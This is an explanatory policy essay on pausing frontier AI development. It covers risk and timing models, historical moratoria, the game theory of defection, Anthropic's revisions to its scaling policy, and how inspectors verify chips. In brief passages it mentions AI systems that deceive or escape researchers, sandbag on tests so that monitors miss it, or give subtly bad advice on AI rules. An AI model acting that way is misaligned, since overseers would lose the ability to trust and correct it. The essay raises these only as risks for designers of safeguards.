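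Safety research may take much longer, and nobody knows how much a month of it reduces the risk. The economist Li Gan (2026) shows why this matters in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the research takes about 17 months in total.

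Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less productive, the regulator must accept either more danger or a longer delay, however the company arranges its work.

Gan also describes a schedule that is fairly close to the best possible. The company first works only on safety, then follows its original development path, later than planned. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its old path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest research productivity for which this works, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.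 But customers would get nothing for two years, which few companies could survive. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 per cent of the value of five years' service.

The 75 per cent figure is an example from AI Futures Project, not a measurement. Gan's schedule also depends on whether lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. Even so, new chips keep arriving during a pause, and the parties can decide in advance to use them for safety research instead of letting them build up for the restart.

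### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Unlike Gan, Bostrom counts the deaths during a pause that superintelligence might have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon. He asks which timing would give people alive today the longest life expectancy.

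Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, and launching had a probability *x* of killing everyone, it would increase life expectancy whenever

> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent, but that doesn't make such a risk acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Accounting for this aversion to risk, as later versions of his model do, generally lengthens the wait.

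The choice is also rarely now or never. If safety research reduces the risk every year, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

> yearly fall in risk > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

where *P* is the present risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). When the risk is 20 per cent, it has to be falling by about 1.9 percentage points a year to justify waiting. The next table applies this rule to different rates of progress.

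| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of its current level | Best wait if the risk starts at 20 per cent | Best wait if it starts at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | None | 8.8 years |
| 20 per cent | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when progress on safety is neither very fast nor very slow. If it is very fast, researchers soon make AI safe enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

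These numbers are sensitive to the assumed death rate. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population each year, roughly a third of the 2.5 per cent in his formula. The formula spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the 3.2-year wait in the table becomes about eight years. Designers should therefore not treat the short waits as firm upper limits.

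In arguing for a late pause, Bostrom also assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system, because they can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, progress at the earlier pace for several years, and very slow progress after that. On these assumptions, it is often best to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

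Nobody has tested this timetable. A finished system might deceive the people studying it or escape from them, in which case having it in the laboratory would be the main danger. A late pause also requires everyone with a comparable system to wait. Someone who speeds up development because they expect to pause later may be unable to pause if a competitor keeps going.

Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests, in which decision-makers launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works better than choosing a date in advance. An agreement could similarly set a minimum pause and let test results determine how much longer it lasts, provided the parties agree on the tests beforehand.

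His calculations cover only people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, but acknowledges that concern for them could justify very long delays if the delays lowered the risk of extinction. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military projects, and says his results aren't a policy recommendation. Häggström nevertheless considers the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

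Even by Bostrom's measure, a long delay can be right. Suppose ten years of work would reduce the risk to 5 per cent. With his death rate, waiting would lengthen people's expected lives if the risk from launching immediately were above about 25 per cent. With the lower death rate, the threshold is about 11 per cent. Someone who thinks the present risk is 75 per cent should therefore prefer to wait under either death rate.

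### Plan A and the case for a decade

In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the plan and its timing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, then move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. Some of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts.

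These systems then work on alignment and other problems inside secure data centres, while people and other AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour. So the plan is mostly to advance AI slowly under supervision, with a long pause near the highest level of capability. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year.

Alexander gives several reasons for ending a pause within a decade or two. International agreements break down, as when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and New START expired in 2026. Even if inspectors find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, a country could use the rest in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that such an effort would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As chips and training methods improve, a university's computers might also become enough to train dangerous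 AI. During a pause, the world remains exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that better AI might reduce.

Each of these limits is uncertain. The estimate for the secret project assumes that inspectors miss very few chips, and a large hidden data centre would shorten the time available. The agreement would also have to survive at least two American presidential elections. The stop in the 2030s is useful only if AI can be capable enough to do difficult safety research while people can still contain it. Supporters of a complete halt doubt that such a level exists.

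The pauses in Plan A and Bostrom's proposal differ greatly in length, but both plans save the main stop for when AI is already very capable. The AI Futures Project likewise points out that simple limits on research computing gain most of their extra time early, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for research. A designer with only a year of pause to use should probably save much of it for later.

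### What three earlier pauses produced

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. It worried, for example, about bacteria with genes from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers generally complied, although no law required it.

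In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and journalists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Working groups had already written reports on different kinds of experiment. The participants agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger, to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and to keep postponing the most dangerous work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as scientists became less worried.

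Asilomar succeeded quickly in part because its organisers kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Most participants also wanted to resume the research, which encouraged agreement but drew criticism. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. AI developers who decided among themselves when to restart would face the same objection, with far more money at stake.

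The US government began a different kind of pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding *gain-of-function* experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. This halted 21 projects, ten of which the National Institutes of Health later exempted. An official biosecurity advisory board led the review. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific analysed the risks and benefits in a report of about 1,000 pages, an ethicist wrote a separate study, and the National Academies held two public meetings.

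The board made its recommendations in May 2016, but the government did not lift the pause until December 2017, when it introduced a new system for reviewing such projects before funding them. The pause lasted 38 months, half of them after the board had finished. Critics complained that the new reviews were secret. In 2019 the journal *Science* revealed that officials had approved two influenza projects without announcing it. The system also didn't cover privately funded research. The first pause did not settle the question, and in May 2025 the White House ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

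William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, tried to give governments more time before they went to war. In 1913 and 1914 he signed about 30 treaties, including with Britain, France and Russia, and about two-thirds of them came into force. If diplomacy failed, the two countries had to submit their dispute to a five-person commission. Each government appointed one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments chose the fifth member together. The commission normally had a year to report, and neither country could go to war before then. Afterwards both were free to act as they wished.

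The treaties produced very little. Germany never signed one, so the United States had no obligation to wait for an inquiry when the two countries came into conflict over submarine warfare. Governments also failed to fill vacancies on the commissions. No commission decided anything until the early 1990s, when the United States and Chile used their treaty to set compensation for the 1976 murders of Orlando Letelier and Ronni Moffitt in Washington. The treaties may have encouraged diplomats to settle other disputes, but there is no good way to tell. Bryan had wanted countries to stop expanding their armed forces during an inquiry, but most of the treaties left this out, so a country could use the year to prepare for war. An AI company could similarly use a pause in training to stockpile chips.

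### Why negotiators settle at the last minute

A deadline helps people finish, but it also encourages them to wait. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, a 1988 paper by the economists Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker and the psychologist J. Keith Murnighan, reported experiments in which pairs of people negotiated anonymously by computer over how to divide lottery tickets for a cash prize. If they didn't agree within a few minutes, neither got any tickets. Many agreements came in the final seconds, and some pairs ran out of time. Changing the conditions of the experiment affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

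Governments negotiating a treaty also tend to reach agreement around the deadline, although they have more issues to settle than two people in a laboratory and answer to voters and legislatures. The interim nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2014 and was supposed to last six months. Negotiators extended it to November and then to June 2015, and reached the final agreement two weeks after that last deadline. Asilomar's organisers also worked close to their deadline, drafting their closing statement on the conference's last night.

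Delegates who expect an extension have less reason to compromise before the official end date. Doubling a one-month convention to two months may therefore add only a little serious bargaining. Refusing every extension would also be dangerous, because some delegations would run out of time. Short extensions tied to specific unfinished work are a reasonable compromise. (The voting rules for extensions belong with the rules for ending the pause.) Separate deadlines for each subject would also help, because delegates would have to make some difficult concessions early.

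Research needs a different timetable from diplomacy. Scientists who need three more weeks to finish an experiment may have a good reason for an extension, but diplomats who have not yet made an offer usually do not. The agreement should let the parties extend a hold on training to finish research without reopening every other deadline.

### What should be ready on the first day

Negotiators could easily spend the whole of a one-month pause arguing about procedure. To avoid this, the parties should write the agenda beforehand as a list of questions that the delegates can answer. For example, they could replace the vague topic "AI and space" with "Should the ban on claims continue for five years?" They will need to reserve time for unexpected issues, but most of MacAskill's subjects are already known.

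The United States and China have begun to build channels they could use to plan a pause. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both governments to use their September 2026 dialogue to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. It didn't expect that meeting to produce a treaty, but officials could use later meetings to prepare an agenda and rehearse a pause.

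Each government should also name its delegates and deputies in advance and decide what they may agree to without asking for new instructions. Vacancies should be filled automatically, so that seats don't stay empty as they did on Bryan's commissions. Some delegates should have no financial interest in restarting AI development. Governments need to decide who will speak for people without a delegation, and how countries that want to attend will prove that they have paused.

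Negotiators work faster from a single draft than from rival ones. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote one text for Egypt and Israel and revised it 23 times in 13 days. For an AI convention, lawyers could draft one text for each subject, with alternative wordings for the disputed parts and an interim rule that applies if the delegates can't choose between them. The lawyers should also find out which provisions each government can apply at once and which need approval from its legislature.

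The parties need a list of research questions whose answers would change their decisions. The questions should be specific, because a goal as broad as "make AI safer" gives scientists no priorities. One such question is whether monitors can catch a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. If monitors can, the parties might restart training in small steps. If not, the parties might continue the halt. From the start of the pause, researchers will need access to the relevant models, secure places to test them and enough computing power.

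The AI Futures Project suggests reserving about 25 per cent of each company's computing power for safety research and 70 per cent for customers. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. They would have little reason to disguise ordinary AI development as safety research, because their competitors would benefit too. But if the rules required too much openness, companies might keep their best models out of the experiments. The group therefore recommends testing the rules now with a smaller share, perhaps starting at 5 per cent.

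AI tools could help the delegates compare drafts, translate proposals, look for loopholes and predict the effects of a rule. There is some evidence that they can also help people find common ground. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI system write statements for small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the participants weren't negotiating for rival governments, and the system didn't check whether their claims were true.

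Delegates who use AI tools will have particular reason to be careful when the subject is AI itself. A company that supplies the tools could influence a decision about its own business, or see a government's confidential positions. A misaligned model might give subtly bad advice about how much freedom to allow future models. Even an aligned model can be wrong, as METR's investigators found with the AI agents that helped them.

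The parties should therefore approve particular models before the pause begins and keep those models available while it lasts. Each delegation should run its tools on computers it controls and compare answers from different developers' models on important questions. Human experts should check any claim that could decide a vote. In a rehearsal, organisers could plant errors in a draft treaty and see how many the delegates and their tools find.

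## Why promises to pause get broken

A government or company can sign a pause agreement in good faith, prepare for it well and still want to carry on when the threshold is reached. Its reasons for making the promise may be gone by then, even if its values haven't changed.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it includes a step the planner will no longer want to take when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even to a government that wants the best for everyone and knows exactly what its policies will do.

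One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody lived. The government announces that it will never build dams there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But people can see that the government will want to protect houses once they stand on the plain, so they build there anyway, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

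The mathematics shows what goes wrong. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, *x*₁ and *x*₂ the decisions other people make, and *S* the value of the result to society. People choose *x*₁ with an eye to what they expect the government to do later, so *x*₁ depends on π₂. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats *x*₁ as fixed, and chooses so that

> ∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) = 0

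A government that could bind itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

> (∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

This term is the value of what people do earlier because they expect π₂. The two governments choose the same policy only if the term is zero, meaning the promise either changed nobody's behavior or changed it in ways that didn't matter.

For a promise to pause, the responses in *x*₁ include rivals signing the same agreement, legislators holding off from stricter laws, and cautious researchers taking jobs at the company. Suppose a developer gains 30 from these responses and would lose 20 by pausing. The promise is worth making. But when the threshold arrives, the developer already has the 30, so it compares the 20 it would lose by pausing with the future trust it would lose by breaking its word, which might be worth 15. It therefore breaks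 the promise, even though it would lose no more by pausing than it expected.

### Why the threshold is the hardest moment

A developer will probably also have more to lose by pausing than when it made the promise. A pause starts when AI has become very good at something, and the skill that causes alarm is often one that customers and governments want. If AI has doubled the speed of research, a developer that stops for three months gives up as much progress as it used to make in six.

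More money is also at stake by then. In July 2026 Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40 per cent. Martin wrote in September, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Investors' reactions are hard to predict. AI stocks fell that week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown, but Anthropic's shares jumped in November when it held back its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Neither reaction shows how much a long halt to training would cost.

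The danger also increases as the threshold approaches, which strengthens the case for pausing. But a developer keeps much of the gain from carrying on, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an accident. Its self-interest therefore favours carrying on, unless its leaders believe an accident would ruin them too.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

A developer's actions also depend on what it expects its rivals to do. The table shows what each outcome might be worth to one of two competing companies under two sets of assumptions.

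| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pause | 60 | 60 |
| This company carries on and its rival pauses | 100 | 50 |
| This company pauses and its rival carries on | 0 | 0 |
| Both carry on | 20 | 20 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does. It gets 100 instead of 60 if the rival pauses, and 20 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. So both carry on and get 20 each, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if they both paused.

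In an *assurance game*, a company that knows its rival has paused does best by pausing too. It carries on only because it fears that the rival will carry on. If *q* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 60*q* and carrying on is worth 50*q* + 20(1 − *q*), so pausing is the better choice when *q* is above two-thirds.

Inspections can be enough to solve an assurance game, because they give each company confidence in the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knows its rival has stopped also knows it can earn 100 by cheating, so the parties need penalties as well.

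Axios and Martin both say the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. But Martin explains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That fits an assurance game just as well, because pausing alone is the worst outcome in both games. To tell which game the companies are in, we would need to see what one does once it is sure its rivals have stopped, and that has never happened.

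Which game the companies are in depends largely on what they believe about AI.

| Belief | Closer to a prisoner's dilemma | Closer to an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| How long the winner's lead will last | Permanently | A few months |
| How likely the winner is to lose control of its AI | Very unlikely | Likely enough to frighten the winner |
| Whose AI would be safest | Each company thinks its own | Nobody's would be safe |

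The second belief alone can change the game. Suppose that carrying on alone is worth 100 if all goes well and −100 if the company loses control of its AI. If the probability of losing control is *p*, carrying on alone is worth 100 − 200*p*, which is less than 60 when *p* is above 20 per cent. A company that puts the danger at 30 per cent would be happy to stop alongside its rival. But a rival that puts it at 5 per cent would cheat, which gives the first company good reason not to stop.

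The third belief may be the hardest to change. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that if each laboratory believes it is more careful than its competitors, each will conclude that it should keep going. Fear of AI can therefore give laboratories a reason to race to build it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so this doesn't rule one out. His argument is stronger if those companies would rather race than have everyone stop, which game theorists call *deadlock*. Assuring such a company that the others would pause too would not persuade it to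 join.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats now may lose cooperation later. If each side in the prisoner's dilemma above would respond to cheating by never pausing again, then pausing is the better choice as long as the chance of another equally important round is at least (100 − 60)/(100 − 20), or 50 per cent. If carrying on alone is worth 200, the figure rises to 78 per cent. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to decide the race for good will not expect another round.

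### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a party has promised to pause and is thinking about cheating. Keeping the pause is worth 60 to it, cheating unseen is worth 100, and cheating and getting caught is worth −20. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth

> (1 − *d*) × 100 + *d* × (−20) = 100 − 120*d*

This is no more than 60 when *d* is at least one-third. More generally, if *K* is the value of keeping the pause, *C* the value of cheating unseen and *P* the value of getting caught, the pause holds when

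> *d* ≥ (*C* − *K*) / (*C* − *P*)

| Value of cheating unseen | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33 per cent |
| 200 | 64 per cent |
| 400 | 81 per cent |
| 1,000 | 92 per cent |

Inspectors who were good enough when the parties signed may therefore be inadequate when the threshold is reached, even if they perform as well as before. If the prize has doubled to 200 and the inspectors can't improve, the parties would have to make the penalty much harsher. Getting caught would have to be worth −220 instead of −20 for a one-third chance of detection to be enough again.

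Late detection may not deter cheating, because a company caught after it has built a much better model may keep most of what it gained. If a cheater who is caught still ends up with more than the 60 it would get from keeping the pause, even certain detection won't deter it. False accusations make honesty less rewarding. If an honest party has a 10 per cent chance of receiving the cheater's punishment, keeping the pause is worth only 52, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 33 to 40 per cent.

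### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once paused nuclear testing for almost three years with no treaty and no inspectors. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if the others did. The Americans and British went ahead with tests they had planned, and the Soviet Union resumed testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

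Their promises to pause nuclear testing were loose. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he said he would give notice first. The Soviet government promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The parties also hadn't agreed on exactly what they were giving up, and American scientists carried out a few dozen experiments with nuclear yields so small that their government did not count them as tests.

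On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told weapons scientists about the decision in July, while the Geneva talks were still going on. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new series of atmospheric tests. President Kennedy concluded that his country should never again accept a moratorium without inspections.

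The detection formula helps explain why the pause lasted as long as it did. Nobody could hide a large test in the atmosphere, because the wind carries radioactive debris across borders. Small underground tests were much harder to detect, and Western officials worried about them throughout the pause. But there is no good evidence that either side used them to cheat on a significant scale.

The formula also shows why near-certain detection didn't preserve the pause. The Soviet Union didn't try to hide its tests. Its military wanted to test new designs, the crisis over Berlin had made a show of strength more attractive, and the main penalty was that the Americans would start testing too. Khrushchev had come to prefer accepting that penalty to keeping the pause. Inspectors who looked only for explosions would have given the Americans no warning, but inspectors at the test sites might have seen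 the preparations. An AI agreement has the same weakness if a party can prepare a training run during the pause and withdraw on the day it is ready.

### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key developers. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it.

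No laboratory paused. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, launched a new AI company, xAI. Felstead thinks the laboratories ignored the letter because none could be confident that the others would pause too.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Some developers, including Amodei, thought the models of the time were too weak for a pause to achieve much, and would probably have refused even with perfect inspections. No company had promised to pause, so none broke a promise. The letter is better evidence of how hard it is to get anyone to pause first when there are no inspectors, no penalties and no way to know who else will stop.

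### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a promise on its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each level. Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

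Anthropic's original policy addressed some of the temptations to break a pause. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. It said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only after consulting governments.

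Anthropic loosened these terms in stages. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, calling it unnecessarily complex. About two months later, it first applied its third safety level to a model. In May 2025 it also narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said such theft added little to the risks the standard addressed. That month, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum published a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

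The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 still promised to "pause training" if security fell behind. But a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the total risk in that case. It said that it would then admit how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate.

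In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the general promise with two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Of the second list, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the sentence "But we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company still promises to delay its work in some situations:

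| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
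| A careless competitor is close behind | No promise to delay |

Anthropic therefore dropped the promise for a close race, when pausing would hurt it most, and kept it only for situations where a pause would be least damaging. About five weeks later, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but other companies can't plan around a pause that Anthropic hasn't committed to.

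### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

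The company also argued that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

Karnofsky also describes how the promise affected people inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause that could badly damage Anthropic, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, designers have serious reason to worry that a stricter promise can make measurements less honest when the organisation measuring a threshold would also be harmed by the pause.

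He also thinks rigid promises can bind a company to the wrong precautions, since nobody can predict what will matter most in a few years. He prefers ambitious public goals that a company can reach, and compares this to a runner trying to beat a personal best instead of the world record. He expects no frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI paused training for two weeks that summer, and in November *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put releases on hold. These are partial exceptions, but both companies set their own terms.

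Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

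Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and a reader of Mowshowitz's post asked where he had called it empty beforehand. Chris Painter of METR was more sympathetic and liked the new requirement to publish risk reports. But Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* also reports his warning of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single step causes alarm.

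Anthropic rewrote its promise before it reached the point of having to pause. The new promise came under strain nine months later, when Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatically accelerated research. Under the 2025 policy, a very similar threshold would have required security strong enough to stop thieves working for a state. Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to achieve that in time without something like a pause.

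This looks like time inconsistency, but Anthropic says it learned that the promise was badly designed, whereas the government in Kydland and Prescott's model learns nothing new between making its promise and breaking it. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more, and both may have played a part. An agreement can reduce this doubt by requiring someone other than the promiser to approve any amendment, and by setting a long notice period before a weaker rule takes effect.

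### Promising to pause if others do

Anthropic took a different position in June 2026, when its essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company wrote that it expected to do so itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

A company that promises to pause only if its rivals do avoids the worst outcome, which is stopping while they carry on. It also claims publicly to be in an assurance game, where it would want to stop if the others did, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where it would want to carry on. If several developers made the same claim, governments would know that the main obstacle was a lack of trust and could concentrate on inspections. But the promise requires nothing of a company until others act, so one that intended to cheat could make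 it just as easily. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before calling for a pause, which gives Chinese rivals another reason to doubt its motives.

Conditional promises can also leave each side waiting for the other. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word and never stop. They need an agreed date for the pause to start, or an outside body that tells them both to stop at the same time.

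A pause is also harder to start when more developers have to join. If five other developers are needed and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 59 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it falls to 33 per cent. The parties could let the pause begin without a developer that is far behind, but they would have to agree beforehand on who counts as near the frontier.

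Anthropic acknowledges many of the conditions that a credible pause still lacks. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because whoever continues could inherit the lead. Anthropic points out that governments have built inspection systems for other technologies, but that this took decades.

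Even if all this existed, Anthropic has said only that it "expects" to pause. The promise to stop once others have stopped is also open to time inconsistency, because carrying on could bring the greatest advantage at that point. By November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he still favored slowing down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is also conditional, but inspectors cannot check whether Anthropic's leaders hold that belief.

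American companies that tried to turn their conditional promises into a contract would also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. Felstead warns that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. Companies that lost in court could owe three times the damage they had caused. A pause that each company chose independently would carry little of this risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement. If Congress required developers to stop at a stated threshold,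 the risk would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

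## Making a promise to pause hold

A penalty deters nobody if cheating goes unnoticed, so a designer should work out what inspectors can see before choosing penalties.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors must confirm both that a country's declared computers are doing only what the country says and that it has no undeclared ones.

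Declared computers are easier to monitor than undeclared ones. Inspectors can enter the data centre, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure the electricity and network traffic that reach the chips. They can also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, they can require the operator to switch off the chips and then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect these measures to be enough at known sites, although they assess only technical feasibility. Companies would worry about inspectors seeing trade secrets and customer data.

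New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to its data centre. If a factory refused, governments could cut off its supplies.

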